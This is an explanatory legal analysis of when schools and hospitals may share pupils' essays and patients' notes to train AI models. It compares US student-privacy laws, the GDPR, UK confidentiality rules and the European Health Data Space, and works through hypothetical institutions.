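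An operator would take a considerable risk by selling de-identified essays to an AI company, more than by using them. The law bars operators from selling "a pupil's information, including covered information", with narrow exceptions. Covered information means identifiable information or materials, so the broader phrase "a pupil's information" may include essays without names. The permission to share also mentions only aggregated data, and 150,000 separate essays are hardly aggregated.

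The law exempts general-audience services not designed or marketed for schools, even if pupils can reach them with a school login. If a pupil pastes an essay into a consumer chatbot, AB 1159 does not stop the chatbot's owner from training on the essay. A school edition of the chatbot would be covered.

Districts are not operators either. If Birch were in California and sent its own copies of the essays directly to an AI company, FERPA would still limit what it could send. But the training ban concerns information that the operator's own product created or gathered, and a company that received the essays in a file could argue that its product did neither. Supporters describe the law as protection against suppliers, and it leaves the district's own decision to share mostly to FERPA.

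**Sensitive subjects.** Operators also may not knowingly collect, use, keep or disclose identifiable information about a pupil's immigration status, sexual orientation, gender identity, or reproductive or sexual health. An essay website cannot easily stop pupils from writing about these subjects, but it can keep their essays out of any dataset.

**The right to sue.** Students who suffer actual damages, and their parents, may sue the operator individually or on behalf of a group. They can recover their losses or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, as well as punitive damages and legal fees. They must first give the operator 60 days' notice, and the operator can block the suit by correcting the problem within that time. The student must also send a copy of the complaint to the attorney general within 10 days of filing.

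These conditions will keep many cases out of court. Becca Cramer-Mowder of Privacy Rights Clearinghouse told the senators that actual damages are very hard to prove in privacy cases. A pupil whose essay helped to train a marking program has usually lost no money. The prospect of a class action may still deter suppliers more than public enforcement has, because the earlier laws led to only one public enforcement action in about a decade.

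### The arguments over the California law

Supporters argue that training is a more permanent use of data than others because a company cannot easily take back what a model has learned. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse adds in *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026) that students have little choice when a course requires a particular product. The group also told legislators that major AI companies already promise not to train on data from their education products, so the law would hold every supplier to the same commitment and districts would not each have to negotiate for it.

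*Tech companies are selling kids' data* (Echelman, 2026) reported that unions representing teachers, professors and nurses backed the bill, while TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The College Board, which runs the SAT, argued that the training ban would effectively deny Californians educational tools with AI features. The Assembly committee replied that companies could still train on de-identified data. That answers most of the objection, since a supplier can also build its tool on a model trained elsewhere, but it does not help a developer whose model needs detailed profiles of individual learners, which are difficult to de-identify.

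Business groups also feared costly lawsuits. College bookstores objected that colleges already control their suppliers through FERPA contracts and that the law might cover organisations working for the colleges. The final text partly addresses these objections by letting operators send students messages about course materials, payments and returns.

Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who chaired the June hearing, raised a harder objection. He argued that California's constitution protects privacy by letting people decide about their own data, and that many college students are adults. Earlier in the hearing, Cramer-Mowder had answered a similar concern from another senator by saying that agreeing to a privacy policy is not a free choice when a student must accept it to hand in graded homework. Her reply is convincing for products that a course requires. It is less convincing for a graduate who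 would gladly give old essays to a developer, but the law does not prevent this, because students may still download and share their own work.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Education Law 2-d and its regulations forbid schools and their contractors to sell pupils' identifiable data or use them for a commercial or marketing purpose. The definition includes using the data "to develop, improve or market products or services to students". Training a commercial marking program on these data would seem to count, although a company might argue that it sells to schools, not to students. In 2024 the College Board paid a $750,000 penalty to settle claims that it had shared and sold student data in breach of New York's law.

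Illinois expanded its Student Online Personal Protection Act in 2021. Suppliers may use identifiable information to maintain and improve their own products, but they may not sell it. They must sign a written agreement with the school, which the school must publish. The 2021 text has no separate clause on AI training, so whether the act permits it depends largely on what "improve" means.

| | California, AB 1159 | New York, Education Law 2-d | Illinois, 2021 text |
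|---|---|---|---|
| Training on identifiable data | Banned for operators, with a disputed permission to improve the product | Probably a banned commercial purpose if the product is for sale | Arguable as product improvement |
| School's main control | Review of the de-identification method | Contract and privacy terms | Published written agreement |
| Who can act | Students, parents and public authorities | Public authorities | Attorney general |

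New York's wording is the simplest for a district to apply, because it depends on how the company will use the data. California's is more explicit about AI but does not resolve the argument over product improvement. Parents in Illinois can at least read the agreement, though publishing it will not protect anyone in a district where no one reads it.

### Essays and lessons that researchers have shared

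Researchers have shared pupils' work for years, usually after removing identifying details. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation sponsored the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a public contest to build essay-marking software. The organisers released about 13,000 marked essays by American pupils in grades 7 to 10. Software replaced names, places, organisations, dates and similar details in the essays with numbered placeholders.

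Birch would have to do something similar. The organisers also masked some ordinary capitalised words, so a marking program could not learn from those words whether a pupil had used capital letters correctly. Replacing names with realistic substitutes, as Million Tutoring Moves did, preserves more of the writing.

Demszky and Hill combined consent with de-identification in *The NCTE Transcripts* (2022), a collection of anonymised transcripts of 1,660 mathematics lessons from grades 4 and 5. Researchers on another project had recorded the lessons between 2010 and 2013, in the classes of 317 teachers across four school districts. Parents and teachers had agreed that researchers could keep the de-identified data for later research.

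The recording team could ask for permission in advance because it was already asking to film the lessons, whereas Birch collected its essays for teaching and would have to contact families afterwards. Permission for future research does not clearly cover a commercial product, so a company that wants to train on such a collection should check both the consent and the licence.

### Testing the request for Birch's essays

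Suppose 90,000 of Birch's essays discuss set books or general topics, and the other 60,000 are personal stories.

| Route | Does it fit the company's program? | Essays available |
|---|---|---|
| Written consent | Yes, if the form describes the product and its sale | 45,000, if three in ten families agree |
| School official | Only for a program built for Birch | 150,000, for Birch's program alone |
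| Studies exception | Doubtful, because the company is developing its own product | None on a cautious reading |
| Directory information | No | None |
| De-identified release | Yes, if Birch can support its determination | 90,000 to start with |

Birch's best option is to de-identify the 90,000 essays on set topics and withhold the personal stories. Essays about novels should contain fewer details about their writers. If they average 0.4 identifying details each, they contain 36,000 in total, and software that catches 97.7% would miss about 830. Staff could then search for the names on Birch's enrolment list, which outside software would not have, and read a sample by hand. The teachers' comments also need de-identifying, because teachers often address pupils by name.

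Birch should also delete school names, leave out any code that links essays by the same pupil, and record why it concluded that a reasonable person in the community could not identify the writers. It could remove the identifiers itself or hire a contractor as a school official to do it. The AI company should not receive the original essays for this step, because it would be handling them for its own product.

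If Birch were in California, it would have to release its own copies of the essays, because a supplier that sold them could violate AB 1159 even after removing every name. In either case, permission under FERPA does not give the company the copyright, which pupils generally own. Unless Birch is willing to rely on fair use, it will still need to write to families, and it could ask for the copyright licence and FERPA consent in the same letter.

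## Finding a legal basis in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the GDPR, a hospital that wants to train a model on patients' records must meet two requirements. Article 6 requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Article 9 prohibits using health data, and data on matters such as religion and ethnic origin, unless one of its exceptions applies. Removing identifiers is itself a use of personal data, so a European hospital must meet both requirements before it de-identifies its notes. HIPAA, by contrast, treats de-identification as part of the hospital's operations.

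### Article 6 and Article 9 together

Article 6 has six legal bases, and three of them suit AI training: consent, a public-interest task laid down in law, and legitimate interests. An organisation can use legitimate interests only if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Companies usually rely on this basis, but public authorities cannot use it for their official tasks, so a public hospital usually relies on its public task. The table shows likely combinations if Alder were a public hospital in the EU.

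| Use of Alder's records | Article 6 | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a patient | Public task | Health care |
| Sepsis model for Alder's own wards | Public task | Management of health care, or research, depending on national law |
| University study of heart failure | Public task | Scientific research |
| Company's discharge-letter model | Legitimate interests or consent | Explicit consent, or research if the work qualifies |

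Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Patients who depend on a hospital may not feel free to refuse. Withdrawal is also difficult to carry out after training, because the hospital can delete a patient's notes but cannot easily remove what a model has learned from them. For these reasons, many European hospitals ask patients' permission on ethical grounds but use the public task as their legal basis.

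The research exception applies only if EU or national law provides for the research and protects the people concerned. Article 89 also requires researchers to use no more data than they need, and to use anonymous data if the research can succeed with it. The AI company would therefore have to explain why it needs Alder's coded notes rather than anonymous ones, much as it would before an American privacy board.

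The GDPR does not define research, but its preamble counts privately funded work as research. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted draft guidelines on research and opened them for comment until 25 June, as Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reported. According to APD's *Europe sets after six years how to reuse health data* (2026), the guidelines open the way to reusing clinical-trial data to study other diseases, and the Spanish regulator accepts legitimate interests as a legal basis for commercial research if the researcher weighs them against patients' interests.

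### Compatibility with the original purpose

An organisation that collected data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible if the Article 89 safeguards are in place. For other uses without consent or a specific law, Article 6(4) lists five things to consider. For the company's discharge-letter model they come out as follows:

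- **Link between the purposes.** The notes come from patient care and the model would help with patient care, but the company would sell it to other hospitals.
- **Context.** Patients spoke to their doctors in confidence and would not expect a software company to receive the notes.
- **Nature of the data.** They are health data, which count heavily against reuse.
- **Consequences.** Most patients would notice nothing, but a patient with a rare or stigmatised illness could suffer if someone recognised the notes.
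- **Safeguards.** Coding the notes and keeping them on Alder's system would help.

The company's product would probably fail the test unless the work qualifies as research. The sepsis model should pass easily, since Alder would use it to treat the same kind of patients on the same wards.

The GDPR's preamble suggests that a new use passing the compatibility test needs no separate legal basis, but lawyers disagree about how far a hospital can rely on that. A compatible use still needs an Article 9 exception, and the company still needs its own legal basis as a controller.

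### How Germany and Italy differ

The GDPR leaves much of the research exception to national law and lets countries add conditions for health data, so the same project can be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another.

Germany's Health Data Use Act, in force since March 2024, lets hospitals reuse their existing patient records without consent for quality assurance, medical research and statistics. They must replace names with codes and anonymise the data as soon as the purpose allows. They generally may not pass the personal data to anyone else, although publicly funded groups of institutions may pool data if the regulator agrees.

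Alder could train its sepsis model under this law. It could hire a contractor to act on its instructions, but the act would not allow it to give the AI company notes for the company's own product. The university would need patients' consent or another legal ground, such as the provision in Germany's general data-protection act for research whose benefits considerably outweigh patients' interests.

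Italy traditionally relied more on consent. Until 2024, researchers who could not contact patients had to consult the privacy regulator before starting. A 2025 law on AI declared that certain AI projects in health research serve a substantial public interest. It lets public bodies, non-profit organisations and research hospitals reuse health data without new consent once they have removed direct identifiers. An ethics committee must approve the project, and the organisers must notify the regulator, which has 30 days to block it.

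A company acting alone cannot use the Italian rule, but it can join a research project with a public or non-profit hospital. The Italian rule therefore depends mainly on who takes part and why, whereas the German act depends more on whether the records leave the hospital. Alder's university study would be easier in Italy, and neither law would help a hospital that simply wanted to sell its notes. The European Health Data Space, an EU system for controlled access to health records, should reduce such differences from 2029, when its main rules on secondary use take effect.

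### Data that are anonymous for one party only

A hospital avoids much of this if the data are anonymous. In September 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data are not necessarily personal for everyone just because someone holds the key. Until recently many regulators and lawyers treated such data as personal for everyone.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, the SRB collected comments from shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, kept the key and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. The SRB replied that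 the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands.

The court held that coded data are personal data for a party only if that party could realistically identify the people they describe. But it ruled against the SRB on the duty to inform people, which arises when an organisation collects their data. The data were personal for the SRB at that point, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

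The EDPB applied the ruling to anonymisation in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* of July 2026. Under the draft, data are anonymous for a party if the likelihood of that party identifying someone is insignificant, though it need not be zero. Identifying someone means telling them apart from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, so an organisation can identify a person without learning their name.

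Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous if no record is unique, nobody can link a record to data about the same person elsewhere, and nobody can infer something specific and meaningful about a person in it. A dataset that fails one of these three tests may still be anonymous, but the hospital has to analyse whether the failure lets someone single a person out. If a lender learns from a dataset that people with certain traits often default on loans, and applies this to a new customer, that does not make the dataset personal, because the finding is about a population. The same reasoning should apply to training a model to recognise a disease, as long as the model does not reveal facts about the patients in its training data.

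One of the draft's examples closely resembles Alder's university study. A hospital sends an independent institute excerpts from patient records that do not identify anyone by themselves. The institute decides how to use them and never returns them. Whether the data are personal for the institute depends on what the institute can do, even though the hospital knows who the patients are. The result changes with the arrangement:

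| Arrangement | Personal for Alder? | Personal for the recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| An independent company receives a coded file that it cannot realistically trace to patients | Yes | No |
| A contractor trains a model for Alder on the same file, on Alder's instructions | Yes | Yes |
| The independent company is likely to pass the file to a firm that can trace the patients | Yes | Yes |
| The file still contains patients' names | Yes | Yes |

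### What changes for the hospital that holds the key

The recipient gains most from the ruling, because it needs no legal basis for data that are anonymous in its hands. Freshfields' *Anonymous or not?* (2026) notes that this can hold even if the hospital keeps the key and still treats its own copy as personal. Alder's own duties hardly change, and it would have to do four things.

Alder needs an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 exception to make the anonymous file. The EDPB presumes that the permissions for the original use carry over if the anonymisation belongs to the same activity and serves the same purpose. Alder did not write the notes to supply an AI company, so it needs to justify doing so separately.

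A healthcare provider must tell patients that it will make anonymous data from their records and, after the SRB ruling, who may receive that data. A general notice that "we may use anonymous data for research" would not disclose that an AI company will use the data to train a commercial product.

Alder must protect the key, because the company's freedom may depend on it. In another of the draft's examples, a media company cannot call its shared data anonymous with respect to hackers, because its servers are out of date and hackers could steal the information needed to trace people. If someone stole Alder's key, Alder would have to reassess whether the file is anonymous. Deleting the key would not make the file anonymous for Alder, since staff could still search the original notes for a matching sentence.

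Finally, Alder cannot rely on the company's promise not to identify patients. The EDPB does not treat a ban in a contract as equal to a ban in law, and accepts contract terms only as a supplement to technical measures. An American expert certifying a file under HIPAA can rely more freely on such a promise.

Nearly every free-text note is unique, so a file of notes immediately fails the test on unique records and needs the longer analysis. Leftover names are a bigger problem. At the rates found in the Greek study, about 1,900 of Alder's 1.36 million notes would still contain a complete patient detail. That is only 0.14%, but the draft treats an entire mixed file as personal data unless the holder handles the personal records separately. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that a hospital may assess each record separately, but Alder does not know which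 1,900 notes are affected. Tables of broad age groups, diagnoses and outcomes are much more likely to be anonymous.

### Objections to the draft guidelines

Most critics accept that data can be anonymous for one holder and not for another, but say that anonymity is hard to prove. Digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB*, an essay in a newsletter on EU data policy, welcomes the approach but objects to the long list of people a hospital might have to consider, including investigative journalists, unethical companies, foreign intelligence agencies and cybercriminals. The draft says that not all of them matter in every case, but gives little guidance on when each one does. The essay also argues that the EDPB undervalues audits, access logs and contractual sanctions, and does not make clear how often a hospital must reassess old data or who is responsible for data that have been passed on.

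These are fair objections for a hospital without its own statisticians. The EDPB could meet some of them by saying that particular arrangements, such as a secure environment with independent audits, are normally sufficient. Its caution about contracts is easier to defend, because a patient who has been identified gains little from the hospital's right to sue.

The rule on contractors is more controversial. A contractor must treat coded data as personal whenever its client can identify the people, even if the contractor cannot. Lawyers at Covington, writing in Inside Privacy (2026), call this striking because Deloitte was a contractor, a fact the court could not take into account. Oddly, a company that trains a model for Alder under Alder's control must comply with the GDPR, whereas a company that takes the same file for its own product may not have to. The EDPB argues that without the rule,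 organisations could escape the GDPR by outsourcing. That is a good reason to keep it, but hospitals should not let companies take the data for their own products merely to reduce paperwork.

The consultation closed on 30 October 2026. Sidley expects much of the draft to survive, as has usually happened with earlier guidelines.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to address some of these questions, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member-state governments, must both agree to the package.

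**The definition of personal data.** The Commission wanted the GDPR to state that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers to reject the change. They argued in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, the February 2026 announcement of their joint opinion, that the change went beyond the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also opposed letting the Commission decide which coded data no longer count as personal.

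Their strongest point is that, under the Commission's text, a company could hold Alder's file outside the GDPR even if it planned to sell the file to a firm that could trace the patients. The court had said that data can become personal when an organisation makes them available to someone who can identify the people in them. Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs replied in the National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) that the court had plainly rejected the idea that coded data are personal for everyone. They therefore thought the last sentence needed rewording but the proposal should not be rejected as a whole. Business federations argued similarly, in a paper published by the Czech industry association SPCR (2026), that coded data should be non-personal for anyone without reasonable means of tracing people.

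The governments sided with the regulators and removed the new definition in a draft dated 20 February 2026, described in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. Part of the idea returned in their June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), which contained a new Article 29a on coded data, with a paragraph on passing them to someone who can identify the people. A September draft would have stated that coded data are not personal for an organisation unable to identify anyone, according to Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*.

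Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that the Commission proposed defining scientific research and treating all such research as compatible with the original purpose if the Article 89 safeguards are in place. The proposal would also confirm that research can be a legitimate interest and ease some duties to inform people, according to Mondaq's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus package*. The EDPB and the EDPS supported a common definition.

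A later note by the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed defining research by principles such as independence, a contribution to the public interest, ethical standards and verifiable results. A company that keeps its methods and test results secret would have trouble meeting these principles. The presidency also wanted to exempt genuine research from any further compatibility test, which would help Alder's university study more than the company's product.

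The Commission proposed a provision stating that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train AI. The EDPB and the EDPS thought it unnecessary because the EDPB had already accepted that basis in some cases. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes an April 2026 draft in which EU governments rejected the provision. By September they had put it back.

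The Commission also proposed an Article 9 exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training incidentally. The EDPB and the EDPS welcomed the aim but asked for a clearer scope and for safeguards throughout a system's life. The exception would suit a company that collects web pages, a few of which mention someone's illness, but not one that trains on Alder's notes, which are entirely health data. A company with a legitimate interest under the new rule would still need another Article 9 exception to train on them.

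EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. They kept the existing definition of personal data and added an amendment on coded data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Their text also lets developers rely on legitimate interests for AI training, while people keep their right to object, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl links Germany's vote partly to the lack of an impact assessment. The Austrian privacy group noyb (2026), in *AI*, condemned the vote for creating "massive loopholes for AI".

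None of this is law yet. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, which noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Negotiations with the governments will follow, and any part of the text can still change. As of December 2026, a hospital has to work with the existing GDPR, the SRB ruling and the draft guidelines.

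### Confidentiality in the United Kingdom

The UK's version of the GDPR keeps both permissions, but a British hospital must also respect the duty of confidentiality, which judges developed separately from data-protection law. Staff may not disclose what patients tell them in confidence unless the patient agrees, the law requires or permits it, or an overriding public interest justifies it. Patients implicitly agree to sharing that is needed for their own care, such as a letter from a hospital to a family doctor, but not to sharing for software development.

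In England and Wales, researchers who cannot practicably ask patients for consent may apply under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 to have the duty of confidentiality set aside for a particular project. The Health Research Authority decides research applications on the advice of an independent committee, the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which considers whether the project serves patients and whether the researchers could rely on consent or anonymous data instead. This permission does not replace a legal basis under the GDPR.

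The duty of confidence does not protect anonymous information in the same way. In *Source Informatics* (1999), the Court of Appeal ruled that pharmacists would not breach confidence by selling a company prescription data without patients' names. To judge whether data is anonymous, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator, asks whether a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person without special skills, could identify someone from it. Like the EU's court, the ICO accepts that the answer can depend on who holds the data.

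Since 2018, the national data opt-out has let patients in England refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning. The refusal normally applies to projects that use section 251. It does not apply if the patient consents to a particular study or if the data are anonymous. Roughly one patient in twenty has opted out. If the rate were the same at Alder, the university would lose about 9,200 of the 184,000 patients, and their 68,000 notes, before it applied its own criteria. As with American authorisations, the patients who remain may not be typical.

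The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", including commercial work. People can consent to an area of research, such as heart disease, before anyone has designed the study. Reusing data for research, with proper safeguards, counts as compatible with the original purpose, but an organisation that first collected the data with consent generally needs new consent. Researchers who reuse data they collected themselves need not inform each person if that would take disproportionate effort, but they must still publish the information.

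Members of the House of Lords feared that AI companies would describe ordinary product development as research, and voted to require that research serve the public interest. The House of Commons removed the condition. Its removal matters less for medical records than for other data, because the UK's research exception for health data already requires that the research be in the public interest. The 2025 act also leaves the duty of confidentiality intact, so Alder could comply with the act and still have no right to give identifiable notes to the company.

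### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The best-known British dispute over sharing records with an AI company was about whether the purpose was patient care or software development. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust agreed to give DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, a mobile app that warned doctors when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury. In April 2016 *New Scientist* revealed that the records covered five years and could include HIV status, drug overdoses and abortions.

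Streams applied a formula that the NHS had already adopted and did not use machine learning. The trust argued that the app served patients' direct care, so their implied consent was enough. This argument had some merit, since any patient in the hospital can develop a kidney injury and the app could warn doctors only about patients whose data it held.

But the trust had transferred the records while DeepMind was still testing the app. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, who advised the health service on patients' data, concluded that implied consent did not cover testing. In July 2017 the ICO found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. It found that patients would not have expected this use, that the trust had not told them enough, and that it had not justified using 1.6 million records for a test. The ICO did not fine the trust but required it to find a proper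 legal basis for future tests, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit. The ICO directed its findings at the trust because DeepMind was acting on the trust's behalf.

The same reasoning would apply more strongly to training, which, as under HIPAA, hardly counts as care of the patients whose records it uses. A British hospital would do better to use de-identified records or obtain section 251 support than to call the work direct care. A later claim on behalf of the Royal Free's patients failed in the Court of Appeal in 2024, partly because the judges could not treat so many patients' expectations of privacy as the same.

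### Pupils' data and schoolwork

European data-protection law has no separate statute like FERPA for school records. An essay is personal data if someone can identify its writer. In the Irish case *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a trainee accountant's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. Birch's essays, marks and comments would all fall under the GDPR.

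The GDPR states that children deserve particular protection. Its best-known rule on age, Article 8, covers only consent to online services offered directly to children. Children can consent by themselves from 16, unless their country sets a lower age, which can be no lower than 13. The UK chose 13. Younger children need a parent's consent. The rule does not mean that a 13-year-old can validly agree to a school's plans for their essays.

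Schools often cannot rely on consent, because pupils depend on them. In 2019 the Swedish regulator fined a municipality whose school had used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. Their guardians had consented, but the regulator held the consent invalid because of the school's power over the pupils. A request to reuse old essays puts less pressure on families than a system in the classroom, especially if the school makes clear that refusing won't affect marks. Birch would still need to show that families had a real choice.

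A state school normally relies on its public task as the legal basis for collecting and marking essays. Developing a product for a company is hardly part of that task. The company could claim a legitimate interest, but Article 6 requires special attention to children's interests when weighing that claim. The compatibility test also weighs against sharing the essays, because pupils had to hand them in and could not expect a company to keep them. The 60,000 personal stories may also mention illnesses or a family's religion, which would require an Article 9 exception. Birch could more easily justify removing the identifiers from the 90,000 essays on set topics and releasing them only if they were anonymous in the company's hands.

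England's Department for Education also has a rule based on copyright. In its guidance on generative AI, it tells schools not to let anyone train generative models on pupils' original work without the copyright owner's permission, unless a legal exception applies. As in the United States, the owner is usually the pupil, and a parent has to give permission for a pupil under 18. In its product safety standards for generative AI in schools, the department asks suppliers to follow the same rule and not to train on pupils' personal data for commercial purposes without a proper legal basis.

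The UK's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so it would not help the company. The department's wording refers to generative models and might not cover a program that only assigns marks, but the company would still be copying the essays for a commercial purpose. If Birch were in England, it would therefore have to ask families about all 150,000 essays, including those it had anonymised. Short answers and multiple-choice responses usually carry no copyright, so Birch could share them without asking if they identified nobody.

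## Training on records that stay in a controlled environment

Alder and Birch could let a company train on their records without giving it a copy. The company would send its code to a computer system that the data holder or a public body controls, run the training there, and take away only what the system's controller approves. From 2029 the European Union will require this arrangement for identifiable or coded health records that companies use through its new access system.

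### How a secure processing environment works

TEHDAS's *Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (2025) covers users' work in a secure processing environment, from first access to the export of results. The guideline comes from TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project in which national health agencies and research institutes prepare for the new system. Its guidance is not binding. Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2026), in *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies*, describe the usual stages:

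1. The operator creates an isolated workspace for one project, often a virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer).
2. The data holder sends the records to a preparation area, where staff replace names with codes and link records from different holders.
3. Staff move the prepared records into the project's workspace.
4. The developer's team logs in and trains the model with the tools there.
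5. The team asks to take out its results, and a checker decides.
6. The operator closes the workspace and destroys or archives its contents.

The workspace has no open connection to the internet, so the company has to bring in its software and starting model. If Alder ran the environment, the company would have to trust Alder with its model weights.

Isolation makes records harder to copy, but Lehväslaiho and colleagues concede that a user can still write down what is on the screen, and that no technical measure fully prevents this. They also object to a rule that operators must log users' activities as well as their access. They argue that recording every action invades researchers' privacy and produces too much data to analyse, so operators should concentrate on what leaves the environment. That is sensible for most research, but an operator that has to judge a trained model will still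 want a record of the code and data used to train it.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, several institutions train one model without pooling their records. A coordinator sends the same starting model to each site. Each site trains it on its own records and returns only the changes to the weights, called updates. The coordinator averages the updates, applies them to the model, and sends it out for another round.

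Suppose three hospitals hold 100,000, 60,000 and 40,000 notes, and one of the model's weights starts at 0.50. Training changes it by +0.02 at the first hospital, +0.04 at the second and −0.01 at the third. The coordinator averages the changes in proportion to each hospital's number of notes: (100,000 × 0.02 + 60,000 × 0.04 − 40,000 × 0.01) ÷ 200,000 = 0.02. All three hospitals continue training from 0.52.

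The model updates shared in federated learning can reveal something about the records used to produce them. Lehväslaiho and colleagues therefore distinguish federated learning from federated analysis, in which each site returns only anonymous statistics, such as a count of patients. These statistics can go straight to the researcher, but model updates should stay within a network of trusted environments, and the researcher should receive only the final model, after a privacy check.

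Neither arrangement gives anyone permission to train on the records. Under HIPAA, giving access to a record counts as a disclosure, and the GDPR covers any use of personal data, wherever the computer is.

| Duty | Secure processing environment | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Permission or legal basis for the training | Remains | Remains at every site |
| Permission to disclose records to the developer | Remains if its staff can read them | Falls away for the records, but updates may reveal personal data |
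| Rules on access from abroad | Remain if someone abroad can view the records | Fall away for the records, but may apply to updates |
| Informing patients | Remains | Remains at every site |
| Making the developer delete its copy | Falls away, because it has none | Falls away, because it has none |
| Checking the trained model | Remains | Remains |

Federated learning would help the ten American hospitals that cannot simply exchange records to build a shared model. Each hospital would train on its own patients' records and use the shared model on its own wards, which fits HIPAA's category of quality improvement fairly well. The hospitals should still sign a business associate agreement with the coordinator in case the model updates they send contain PHI. If the coordinator planned to sell the model elsewhere, the dispute over product improvement would arise again.

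### The European Health Data Space

The European Union created the European Health Data Space (EHDS) in Regulation 2025/327. One part of the Regulation covers patients' access to their own records, and another sets up a system for secondary use, run by public authorities called health data access bodies.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The Regulation entered into force |
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for countries to name their access bodies and for the European Commission to set technical requirements for the environments |
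| 26 March 2029 | Most rules on secondary use start to apply |
| 26 March 2031 | The rules extend to genomic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and social and behavioural data |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU may start to join |

Health and care providers, organisations that carry out health research, and companies that develop health products or wellness apps must supply data. Individuals and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover are exempt unless their country decides otherwise. The data include health records, insurance claims and disease registries. The Regulation's preamble mentions free text, audio and images, so the duty covers clinical notes.

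If Alder were in the EU, it could no longer refuse a request just because it disliked the applicant. Once an access body approved a project, Alder would have three months to deliver the records, with a possible extension. If it missed the deadline or withheld records to obstruct their use, the access body could fine it for each day of delay. Alder could recover its costs but not charge a commercial price. It could still make voluntary contracts outside the system, under the ordinary rules.

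Alder would have to describe each dataset, including its source, scope and nature, for a public national catalogue and check the description every year. An EU-wide catalogue would connect the national ones, so a company in Spain could find notes held in Finland.

The company would apply to the access body, not to Alder. It would have to name the people who would see the data, explain the purpose and expected benefit, describe its safeguards, and list the software and computing power it needed. If it wanted coded records, it would also have to show why anonymous data would not be enough.

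The company would need a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, such as legitimate interests. The Regulation supplies the safeguards that Article 9 requires for health data, which removes the main obstacle to the discharge-letter model under the GDPR alone. Countries may not add their own consent requirement, but they may set stricter safeguards for genetic and molecular data, biobanks and wellness apps.

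Any applicant may seek data for health education, for improving care, or for scientific research that benefits patients or health workers. Such research expressly includes developing products and training AI systems. Only public bodies may seek data for public health, policymaking or official statistics. Training a model to draft safer discharge letters should qualify as research, but a company that wanted notes to make a general chatbot more fluent would struggle to show a benefit to health care.

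The Regulation forbids users to process the data for decisions that harm people, for discriminatory decisions on jobs, insurance or credit, for advertising, or for developing harmful products such as tobacco. National ethics rules can prohibit other uses. These bans apply to processing the data, and the text does not clearly cover an insurer that buys a finished, anonymous model and uses it to set premiums. The access body can include specific conditions in a permit, and these should address resale of the model.

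An access body normally has three months to decide on a permit application. The statutory deadlines from complete application to usable data total eight months, not counting extensions. After granting the permit, the access body collects the records, has them coded if necessary, and either keeps the key or leaves it with a trusted third party. A permit can last up to ten years and be extended once, by up to ten more. The environment's operator must delete the data within six months after the permit expires.

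Alder could also apply to become a "trusted health data holder". It would then assess applications to use its data and provide access in its own environment, but the access body would still decide whether to approve each application.

Patients may opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and may reverse the decision later. An opt-out applies only to permits that an access body approves afterwards. If Maria Keller opted out the day after the company received a ten-year permit, her notes could stay in the project for all ten years. Countries may also let public bodies use opted-out patients' records for public health or important research if those bodies cannot get the data another way in time.

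With coded data, some findings can be passed back to the patient. If the company noticed a sign of disease that Maria's doctors had missed, it would have to tell the access body, which would inform Alder. Alder would then tell Maria or her doctor, unless she had asked not to know.

Taking personal data out of the environment, trying to identify patients or using the data for a banned purpose can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

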